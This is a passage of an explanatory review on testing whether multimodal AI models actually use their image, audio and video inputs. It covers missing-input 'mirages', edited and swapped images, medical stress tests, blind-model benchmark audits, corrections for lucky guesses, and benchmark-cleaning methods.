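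In the same card, Mythos 5.1 abstained from factual questions less often than Mythos 5 but also hallucinated inputs less often. This is some evidence that answering factual questions more readily does not make a model invent inputs, at least on the broader measure.

### Blank images and silence

Some testers replace the picture with a plain white rectangle, or the recording with silence, instead of removing it. This is a different test. A model given no picture has only the words of the question, while a model given a blank one also receives the usual series of image vectors, which carry the information that the picture is white.

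The right answer can also change. For a white rectangle, the right answer to "Is there a dog in the picture?" is "no". If there is no picture, the question has no answer, and the model should say so. Similarly, Qwen2-Audio's frequent "yes" in Chang and colleagues' test with silence was a mistake about the input as well as a sign of the model's prior.

Neither method reliably reveals a model's prior. A well-grounded model will report that the rectangle is blank, and a careful one will request the missing picture, so the tester doesn't learn what either would otherwise have guessed. Requiring the model to choose an answer can avoid this problem, but the instruction may affect the choice, as the difference between mirage-mode and guess-mode suggests.

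### Failed uploads

In everyday use, a covered camera would produce a blank image, and a muted microphone would record silence. A missing image is more likely to come from a forgotten attachment or a software fault. Asadi and colleagues point out that an image can also get lost inside a larger system, where one program passes the model's reply to another. The next program, or a doctor reading the final report, would get a normal description with no sign that the image was missing.

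The researchers found that models in the companies' own chat applications noticed missing images more often than the same models did through an API, the interface that other software uses. They suspect that the applications have extra safeguards. But when they added the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the message, the models produced mirages about as often in the applications as through the API. A real failure could leave a similar note in the message if the software recorded the attachment before losing it, so the safeguards may be weakest in one of the cases where people most need them.

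Software could catch many of these failures without relying on the model, by comparing the number of files a message should contain with the number that arrived. This check would miss a file that arrived blank or belonged to another patient.

Asadi and colleagues also describe a companion study of a system for interpreting heart scans. In this system, a coordinating program compares a model's reply with the replies it gives when the question is reworded and when the image is removed. If the reply hardly changes without the image, the program can treat it as a probable mirage. They report that this reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero and preserved its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages.

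## Swapping, editing and damaging the input

Removing a picture can lower a model's score because the model loses information, but also because it refuses to answer or because the prompt is unusual without a picture. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping the question the same and swapping in a picture that changes the correct answer.

### Why a changed picture is stronger evidence

Suppose a model answers that a dog in a photograph has four legs. The tester then shows it a version edited to give the dog five legs and asks the same question. A grounded model has to change its answer to "five". As with the pairs of banana pictures, a model that ignores the picture can't be right both times except by luck.

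When asked about the edited picture, the model can repeat "four", correctly answer "five", or give another number, such as "six". Accuracy counts "four" and "six" as the same error, although only "four" points to a prior. The flip rate, the share of answers that change, doesn't distinguish the correct "five" from "six". A tester who wants to know whether the model followed the picture has to count all three outcomes separately.

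Even an answer of "four" is ambiguous, because the model may have checked the image for extra legs and failed to detect one. A good test therefore also needs evidence that the change is easy to see.

### Yes/no questions about edited pictures

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines 165 original images with 181 that people edited by hand. The editors flipped pictures, reversed the order of video frames, covered parts of an image, and changed letters, objects or colours. All the questions have yes/no answers. Some, such as whether two circles are the same size, make no sense without a picture. Others have a well-known answer that the edited picture contradicts. In one example, the editors swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, and OpenAI's GPT-4V answered as if Delaware were still farther north.

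GPT-4V, the best of 15 models, got 67.6% of all items right but only 38.4% of those with edited pictures. It answered 31.4% of the questions correctly for every picture they came with, compared with 15.6% for random answers. When GPT-4 did the grading, Claude 3 was the only other model to beat random answers on this measure, with 21.8%.

Guan and colleagues also tried to diagnose the failures. They blamed prior knowledge if a model was right about the original picture but repeated that answer for the edited one, and poor vision if it was wrong about the original. By these rules, 22% of GPT-4V's failures came from prior knowledge and 46% from poor vision, with the rest mixed or uncertain.

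The diagnosis is unreliable when an edit reverses the right answer. If a model answered "yes" for the original picture, its only possible errors on the edited one are answering "yes" again or giving no clear answer. A model with no prior knowledge of the subject would also repeat "yes" if it missed a small edit, and the rule would still attribute the error to prior knowledge.

### An extra leg

A model asked for a number can make other mistakes too. Asking for a number also avoids mentioning the expected answer, which can itself mislead a model. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used neutral requests such as "Count the legs of this animal" in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw common animals and add one leg to each, then discarded the unclear pictures by hand, leaving 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three. Other pictures show an Adidas logo with a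 fourth stripe, a flag with a missing star, or a chessboard in the starting position with one piece removed.

Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the main test, they averaged 17% correct, and 76% of their answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted. The researchers later added GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

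| Subject | Mean of the five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 25.8 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 84.7 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 18.2 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| Average | 17.1 | 30.7 |

The average is too high because it includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%, and half of the illusions are unaltered. Without the illusions, the five models average 11%. GPT-5's average is also slightly uncertain. Its scores for game boards and grids match to two decimal places, as do those of xAI's Grok 4, which suggests a copying error.

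Vo and colleagues drew the patterned grids from scratch, each with one cell that breaks the pattern of its neighbours. The models often gave the number that would have fitted the pattern. That mistake depends on the picture rather than on general knowledge, so the models weren't answering blind.

People counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds, so the extra legs are easy to see. To test whether information about the extra legs also reaches a model, Vo and colleagues studied a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder, and the classifier distinguished five-legged from four-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model did no better than chance and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the encoder's output contained the information and the full model didn't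 use it. The five-legged pictures had probably been through an extra round of editing, and the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the legs.

The models made some use of the pictures. The question says only "this animal", yet 94% of the wrong answers about legs were the normal number for the kind of animal shown. The models must have used the picture to recognise a bird or a mammal, then recalled how many legs it normally has rather than relying on the number shown.

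*CounterCount* also supports this explanation. Replacing a name such as "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the usual number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues found a larger effect from removing the backgrounds, which raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%.

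*CounterCount* also includes newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. These runs had reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. Models also overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed and 22% to 36% of those with a part added.

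*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested a possible remedy: showing a model the original and edited pictures together, with neutral labels. Average accuracy across five subject areas rose by 7.8 points for GPT-5 but by only 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4. Two Qwen3-VL models gained about ten points on average but lost 11 and 17 points on questions about whether something was present.

### Six stress tests on medical questions

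A medical image can easily show a different disease from the one a question suggests. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested leading models on medical benchmarks, mainly multiple-choice cases that combine a short patient description with one or more images. They devised six stress tests.

The first test removed the images from two benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA, named after medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on JAMA, so most of the JAMA cases it solved evidently don't need the image.

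For the second test, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the images and 37.7% without them; guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response to a missing image.

The third test shuffled the answer options. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a sign that models rely on the options' positions. With images, its score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they say may be chance. The fall was ten answers and the rise was eight, so chance could explain either. Three other models also did worse without images after the shuffle, but o4-mini's score didn't change.

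In the fourth test, the researchers replaced wrong options with options from unrelated questions. With the image, this made the questions easier, and GPT-5 scored 90.9% when all four wrong options were replaced. Without the image, its score fell to 20%, the level expected from guessing. Its earlier above-chance score without the image had therefore depended on the original options. It may have seen those questions during training, or the wrong options may have contained hints about the right one.

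Gu and colleagues also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Without images, GPT-5's score rose by five points, and two other models gained eight or nine. Random guessing would also gain five points if it excluded "Unknown", because it would choose from four options instead of five. The models seem mostly to have ruled out "Unknown" rather than used it to indicate that they couldn't answer.

### Forty swapped images

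The fifth test is the most informative about grounding. Gu and colleagues chose 40 NEJM questions whose answers are closely tied to specific visual features. They replaced each image with one that supports a different option and left the text alone, so that a formerly wrong option became right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, along with the smallest share of cases in which the model must have been right both times. (The scores are fractions of 120 rather than 40, so they are probably averages of three runs.)

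| Model | Original image | Swapped image | Right both times, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 | 28.3 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 | 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 | 0 |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the large drops that models rely on learned associations between images and answers, and don't interpret the visual evidence robustly. Memorisation could produce these drops. If GPT-5 saw a published case during training, it might recognise the question and give the published answer whatever the new image showed.

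The researchers acknowledge that the swap may also have changed the difficulty, because the new images vary in how clearly they show the disease. This is a serious concern, since they selected the questions for how well the original image fitted its answer. GPT-5 got 83% of these 40 questions right with the original images, but only 66% of the 175 questions in the earlier tests. The replacement images, by contrast, had to fit an option written as a wrong answer to a different picture. Having doctors answer both versions would show how much harder the new images are.

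The scores are also strong evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would miss the new right answer each time it picked the old one, so its two scores could add up to no more than 100%, apart from luck. GPT-5's scores add up to 135%, so it must have switched from the old right answer to the new one in at least 35% of cases.

GPT-4o's score rose slightly after the swap, but a model that never used the images could have produced both scores, since they add up to only 78%. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to grounding. It would help to know which wrong answers GPT-5 gave for the swapped images. Memory is the more likely explanation if they were mostly the old right answers, whereas the new images were probably just harder if the errors were spread over the other options.

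In the sixth test, the researchers asked models to write out their reasoning step by step, which lowered accuracy on about 100 questions for every model except o4-mini. In the explanations, the researchers found correct answers supported by features that weren't in the image, and early misreadings that later steps reinforced.

Gu and colleagues combine the first five tests into a single robustness score. This score is flawed because a model scores higher on the first test the less its performance drops when the images are removed. A model that ignored every image would therefore get full marks on that test.

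### Swapping an X-ray but keeping the report

A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer should have changed. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore used two swaps in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. One replaced a chest X-ray with another that had the same label for the finding in question, and the other replaced it with one that had the opposite label.

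The systems classed as using the image changed 38% to 45% of their answers when a swap changed the label, but also 26% to 31% when the label stayed the same, so many of the changes were unrelated to the finding. Mistral-Small-4 changed about 10% of its answers after one kind of swap and 11% after the other, which gave no sign that its changes followed the finding. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question.

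In practice, a model may also have the radiologist's written report, which often contains the answer. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, measured how much the report reduces the influence of the image. They asked MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, 14 yes/no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays from 293 patients. They then replaced each X-ray with one from another examination, usually of the same patient, and asked the same questions again.

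The answer changed after 4.3% of the swaps with the report in the prompt and 20.9% without it. Neither rate should be close to 100%, because only about a fifth of the swaps changed the label for the finding. But in a run with a slightly different prompt that included the report, answers were no more likely to change when the label changed (4.3%) than when it didn't (4.8%), so the few changes seem to have had little to do with the finding.

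Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out that relying on the report can be sensible, since an expert wrote it after looking at the X-ray. But a good assistant should pay more attention to the image when warned that the report may be wrong. In a smaller version of the experiment, with one question per case, such a warning raised the flip rate only from 1.2% to 1.5%. When the researchers rewrote the relevant sentences of the report to state the opposite, the model's agreement with the original label fell to 4.3%, so it followed the altered text nearly every time.

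The overall rate without a report also hides large differences between findings. For five of the 14 questions, MedGemma answered "yes" at least 97.8% of the time under the original prompt, so a swap could hardly change its answer. Adding a report reduced the flip rate by 13 to 20 points in three other models (two versions of Qwen3.5 and one of LLaVA-NeXT). But those models read the X-rays no better than chance without the report, so they had little image-reading ability for it to displace.

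Flip rates also vary with the task. On SLAKE, a set of medical images without reports, swapping the image changed 81% of answers about which organ it showed and 80% of those about the type of scan. The rate was 36% for questions about abnormalities and 26% for questions that also draw on a store of medical facts. The difference could arise because organs are easier to recognise than subtle disease. A random replacement may also be more likely to show a different organ than to change the correct answer about an abnormality, so the rates alone can't show which tasks the model relies on the image for most.

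### Damage that should leave the answer alone

Unlike a swap, damaging an input leaves the right answer unchanged, so the model's answer should stay the same too. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in SCEval, a test of models that take text, pictures and sound together. SCEval has 273 items from three existing benchmarks and 14 kinds of damage. Four affect the text, such as dropping or shuffling words, seven affect the picture, such as visual noise, blur or covering part of it, and three mute, remove or distort some of the sound. Each kind comes in four strengths, from 10 to 70.

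A test that damages the input works only if the item still supports its original answer. Muting one second of a recording could remove the "not" from "I did not take it". A model that reported the remaining words would be faithful to its input but marked wrong. Covering the only relevant object penalizes a model for answering "can't tell" and may reward one that guesses from its prior.

Kang and colleagues had people check 19,944 damaged pictures and recordings, and kept the 80.5% that were still interpretable. They kept only 64% of the items damaged at the highest strength and 17% of the partly covered pictures. The items they kept are probably easier than average, so the published drops in performance for these kinds of damage are likely too small.

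Nobody checked the damaged text in this way, because the researchers considered it readable by design. That is doubtful when the damage is heavy. They state that the question stays fixed, but in their example item the text channel consists of the question and its answer options. If they damaged that text, some questions may have become impossible to understand.

At the highest strength, visual noise and dropped words each lowered the 14 models' average accuracy by about 11 points, and muting lowered it by about seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on undamaged items, fell from 84.2% to 73.6% with visual noise. Low resolution, blur from poor focus and distorted sound had little effect.

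Kang and colleagues interpret a drop in score when an input is damaged as fragility, but it is also a sign that the model was using that input. A model that ignored the picture would lose nothing, however noisy the picture became. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost only 3.3 points to visual noise, the least of any model, which could mean that it handles noise unusually well or that it relies less on the picture. Swapping the picture could show which, because only a model that uses the picture would change its answer to match the new one.

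Oddly, when the images had heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that obviously broken text may lead a model to rely more on what is left of the picture, but they don't claim to have established this. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered questions from the same small set of items, and a few unusual items could have affected every model.

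SCEval also compares damage with removal, using a measure that Kang and colleagues call the misleading-modality effect. For a channel m, such as the sound, it is

$$M_m=\text{Acc}(m\text{ missing})-\text{Acc}(m\text{ damaged}).$$

Acc is accuracy. If a model gets 70% of the items right with no sound and 64% with damaged sound, the effect is six percentage points. Accuracy can be lower with damaged sound because a damaged recording can suggest a wrong answer. A model that detected the damage could ignore the recording and do at least as well as without it. A positive effect therefore means that the model relied too much on the damaged recording, provided the items were still answerable. The effect is zero for a model that ignores sound.

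If a model refuses to answer when the sound is missing, its accuracy without sound falls, which makes damaged sound appear less harmful than it is. The measure is most reliable when a model answers about equally often in both conditions.

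## Using blind models to audit benchmarks

Researchers can also withhold the input to test a benchmark instead of a model. In a blind test, a model answers the benchmark's questions without the images, sound or video. If it gets most of them right, a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model can see or hear. But blind scores also include lucky guesses, and some of the best-known results don't subtract them.

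### Question-only baselines

*VQA* (2015) introduced a large dataset of questions about photographs. A model that received only the question scored 50.4%, and a version that also received the photograph scored 57.8%. On questions beginning "How many", the question-only model did better, with 43.8% compared with 40.3%.

People who answered without the pictures scored only 40.8%. They had to rely on common sense, while the question-only model had trained on the dataset's answers and learned which were frequent. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) reports the same pattern on another dataset, where people without pictures scored more than nine points lower than a question-only model.

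*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives examples of what such a model can learn. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scores 87%. The question writers were looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about things that weren't in them.

### Two pictures for each question

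To weaken these patterns, Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, in which most questions come with two similar pictures that lead to different answers. They showed online workers a question, its original answer and 24 pictures resembling the original picture. The workers chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture.

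Scoring by pair gives a blind model zero, as with the yellow and green bananas. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, notes this result for an earlier set of paired clipart scenes. Goyal and colleagues instead scored each picture separately.

With training sets of similar size, the language-only model scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 41.5% on VQA v2, while the best model with pictures scored 60.4% and 56.1%. The advantage from having pictures therefore grew only modestly, from 12.2 points to 14.6. One likely reason is that workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was too small in the original picture, and sometimes the workers needed something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow, so the method left some of the strongest priors in place.

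### Filtering with text-only models

Later benchmark designers used language models to find and remove weak questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) argues that many benchmark questions can be answered without their image and that others have leaked into training data. Its replacement benchmark, MMStar, excludes questions that language models answered correctly without the image, and people reviewed every remaining question. The best of 16 multimodal models scored under 60% on MMStar.

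*MMMU-Pro* (2024) applied a similar filter to MMMU, a benchmark of 11,500 college-level questions. It reports that some of the original questions have little to do with their image, and that others need the image in principle but have answer options that let a knowledgeable model work out the answer without it.

Such a filter removes only the questions that the filtering models could answer at the time. Asadi and colleagues later tested three newer models on MMMU-Pro without the images, and the models answered 45% to 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The newer models may know more, or they may have seen some of the questions in training, an exposure that Asadi and colleagues consider inevitable for public benchmarks.

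### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and call the result the mirage score. They calculated it for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

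They also report that on every benchmark, every model's blind accuracy was larger than the improvement from adding images. Their counts contradict this in two cases. Gemini 3 Pro got 32% of MicroVQA right without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points. It got 38% of MedXpertQA-MM right without images, and the images added 40 points. The counts may come from separate runs.

The comparison is also a poor test of a benchmark. Every question in VQA-RAD has a yes/no answer, so random guessing would score 50%, and images could add at most another 50 points. The comparison would therefore make blind accuracy look at least as important as the images, even if every question needed its image.

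### A radiology test without X-rays

The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, this "super-guesser" beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

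The super-guesser had the same kind of advantage as the question-only model of 2015. It was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, while the radiologists presumably had only their medical training. The result shows that patterns in ReXVQA's text are enough for a top score, but it is weak evidence about whether the other models used the X-rays or how well radiologists read them. Training a similar model with the X-rays included would show how much they improve the score.

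### Audio benchmarks without audio

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) is a similar audit of three audio benchmarks. The researchers tested eight models and left the audio out rather than replacing it with silence, because silence can itself affect a model's answers. One question asks for the source of a "moo" sound, which a model can answer without the recording. Without audio, the models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy on average, depending on the benchmark. Foo and colleagues call this ratio the text-prior rate.

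Foo and colleagues also tested the text-only language models underlying the audio models. On MMAU, a benchmark covering speech, music and everyday sounds, the language models averaged 37.4%, while the audio models averaged 44.6% without audio. For Audio Flamingo 3, the difference was 15 points. They suggest that multimodal training strengthens the text prior. However, three of the language models did worse than guessing on at least one benchmark, so the training may also just make models better at choosing one of the options offered.

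Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from similar results. *GlobeAudio* (Tan and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on questions that native speakers of six languages wrote about online recordings. Without the audio, the model's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 47.2%. Tan and Zhang treat this drop as evidence that the questions need the recordings, but the model kept 65% of its original accuracy, the same share that Foo and colleagues treat as a problem on MMAU.

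### Subtracting lucky guesses

Neither the mirage score nor the text-prior rate allows for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess succeeds with probability c, the model's accuracy is

$$a=k+(1-k)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

The share of its knowledge that remains without the input is then

$$\frac{k_{\text{blind}}}{k_{\text{full}}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{full}}-c}.$$

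On MMAU, the eight models averaged 44.6% without audio and 68.6% with it, so the simple ratio of the first score to the second is 65%. Guessing would give 25%. Subtracting that 25% from both scores leaves 19.6 and 43.6 points, and the ratio falls to 45%.

The table applies the same correction to other results. All figures are percentages, and the audio benchmarks come first.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind | With input | Chance | Simple ratio | Corrected ratio |
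|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Mean of eight | 44.6 | 68.6 | 25 | 65 | 45 |
| MMAR | Mean of eight | 34.2 | 56.5 | 25 | 61 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | Mean of eight | 36.0 | 50.0 | 25.9 | 72 | 42 |
| GlobeAudio | Qwen3-Omni | 47.2 | 72.1 | 25 | 65 | 47 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 25 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 25 | 55 | 35 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 20 | 71 | 57 |
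| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 20 | 47 | 25 |

The correction can change which benchmark looks worst. Among the three in Foo and colleagues' audit, MMAU-Pro has the highest simple ratio, but MMAU has the highest corrected one. The correction matters even more for some individual models. DeSTA-2.5's simple ratio on MMAR is 56%, but its corrected ratio is only 5%, because its blind score of 26.1% is barely better than guessing. Audio Flamingo 3 still has a corrected ratio of 72% on MMAU, so the text is enough for most of its success there.

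The formula assumes that a model always picks an option. If a model mostly declines to answer without the image, as GPT-4o did in Gu and colleagues' tests, the formula can give a negative value for knowledge, so testers need to count refusals separately.

An average can also hide parts of a benchmark where the text gives away many answers. Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical recordings in *MedMosaic*, mostly with ten options per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% overall with audio and 38.1% without it, and they conclude that the audio contributes materially. But on questions about lung sounds, where guessing would give 10%, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 36.6% with audio and 63.3% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did slightly better on heart sounds without the audio. An AI model wrote the questions and options, which may have left patterns that other models can use.

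### How much of a recording a question needs

Foo and colleagues also tested whether models need the whole recording. They cut each clip into two, three, four or five equal parts and asked the same question about each part alone. Of the questions that a model answered correctly with the full clip but not without audio, on average only 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole clip, meaning that the model got the question wrong on every part.

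Guessing distorts this figure too, because a question counts as not needing the whole clip if the model answers it correctly from any one part. With five parts and four options, random guesses would succeed at least once 76% of the time. If the rule covers all 14 parts from the different cuts, that rises to 98%. Real models tend to repeat their answers, so they would succeed by chance less often, but the low percentages are still weak evidence that one part is usually enough.

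Average accuracy over the parts doesn't have this problem. When models were given only half of a clip from MMAU, their accuracy fell from 65.9% to 64.6% on music, from 72.8% to 68.3% on everyday sounds, and from 67.2% to 57.5% on speech. Either half of a music clip was usually enough, but half of a speech clip was more often insufficient. The average can't show whether the answer was in the other half or depended on both.

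### B-Clean and its lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to repair existing benchmarks. Each model in a comparison first answers every question without the image. The tester removes any question that at least one model got right, then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images. The tester can also train a text-only model to find more questions to remove.

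Without its optional step, B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks when run with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But it would remove many questions even from a benchmark on which blind models could only guess. Three models guessing among four options would all miss a question with probability (3/4)³, or about 42%, so B-Clean would remove the other 58%. With ten models, it would remove 94%.

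| Benchmark | Options | Removed (%) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75.3 | 57.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74.3 | 48.8 |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77.0 | 48.8 |

The excess over guessing is evidence that the models could answer some questions from the text, but B-Clean can't identify which ones. GPT-5.1 got 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions right without images. By the formula for k, it could answer about 528 of those without guessing and guessed the other 301 correctly.

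On MicroVQA, the three models' correct blind answers also seem to have overlapped little more than they would by chance. If they had been independent, B-Clean would have removed 79% of the questions, close to the actual 77%. A giveaway in a question's text should have helped all three models and so increased the overlap.

B-Clean also discards good questions. With images, GPT-5.1 got about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions right, but only 37 of these were among the 240 that B-Clean kept. GPT-5.1 therefore got about 604 of the removed questions right with images, but only 456 without them. This means it got at least 148 of the removed questions right with the image and wrong without it, and a visual test should keep such questions.

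On the 240 remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, less than the 20% expected from guessing. B-Clean's filtering could explain this even if the images didn't mislead the model. B-Clean keeps a question only if the model's blind answer was wrong, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would score 0%. The remaining questions are also likely to be harder than average. A larger share of them may have a wrong answer key, because a model that works out the true answer never matches a wrong key, with or without the image.

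Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute and recommend them only for comparing the models that took part. Cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points before cleaning and trailed it by 1.1 points, or about five questions, afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely moved, from 68.0% to 68.2%, which is odd because B-Clean had removed 858 questions that the model answered correctly without images. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to two points ahead, which could easily be chance.

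A simple improvement would be to ask each blind question several times, shuffling the options each time, and remove it only if a model is right every time. With four options, a model guessing at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing four trials.

### Training on the test set

Ordinary blind tests measure only what a model can already answer. The super-guesser did so well because it also learned patterns from the benchmark's training questions. The Test-set Stress-Test, by Brown and colleagues, searches the test questions for such patterns, so it works even when a benchmark has no training set.

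The audit uses cross-validation, a standard statistical method. A benchmark's designer randomly splits the questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and tests it on the fifth. The designer then repeats this with each of the other parts as the test, so every question gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. A model that can only guess among four options scores about 25% on every question, instead of full marks on a random quarter of them. Scores for single questions therefore depend much less on luck than B-Clean's do.

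Brown and colleagues compare the trained model's scores with its scores before training, which reflect general knowledge and guessing. Any gain comes from patterns the model learned from the other questions. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B as percentages.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
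| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates, have the strongest answer patterns. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. On VSI-Bench, a model can estimate the size of a dishwasher without seeing it, because the dishwashers in the test are nearly all the same size.

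On MMMU, by contrast, Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other questions, yet GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without images. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score mostly to knowledge from its earlier training. That training may have included some of the MMMU questions, but this test can't detect whether it did.

Testing a blind model without training it would not have revealed the difference between MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Qwen2-7B scored about 25% on both before training, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

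Developers can exploit such patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates and used them to train LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points when it was given the videos and by 18.8 points when it wasn't. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

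A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of patterns, because a stronger model might find some that Qwen2-7B missed. The gain also varied between reruns, from about 13 to 18 points on CV-Bench.

### Pruning with a random control

Brown and colleagues also use the scores to prune benchmarks. They remove the most predictable questions in batches and recalculate the scores after each batch, since removing some questions can make others more or less predictable. To judge the result, they measure the gap between a model's scores with and without the images or video. They compare this with the gap after removing the same number of questions at random.

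Hand-written rules based on answer statistics, not the automated procedure, removed 54% of the questions to produce the published shorter version of VSI-Bench. On this version, the retrained LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video, so the gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average. The automated procedure, run within each type of question, widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

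On MMMU, the automated procedure removed 100 questions and the gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Without a control, this could have looked like a small success. But random removals produced gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the increase is little evidence that the procedure worked.

The models under test don't choose which questions to remove, so this method avoids B-Clean's bias towards questions they happened to miss. But across seven models, the gap widened by more than three points only for the two with the highest blind scores. The hand-written rules also changed what the test measures, by removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Which questions are removed depends heavily on the selection method. Brown and colleagues' language model and a simpler statistical model together selected 1,132 questions for removal from VSI-Bench, but agreed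 on only 68.

### Sorting questions one by one

A question that a blind model can answer may also be answerable from the image alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that sorts questions by whether a model needs the text, the image, either one, or both.

The method, SRCoD, begins with an estimate of how information about the answer is divided between text and image. It then uses answers from a pool of models that receive both the text and the image, only one of them, or neither. It combines these by fitting an item response theory model, which comes from educational testing and separates a question's difficulty from the ability of whoever answers it.

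The result is four probabilities of a correct answer: $p_0$ with neither input, $p_v$ with the image, $p_t$ with the text and $p_{vt}$ with both. The scores for the four groups are

$$\begin{aligned}
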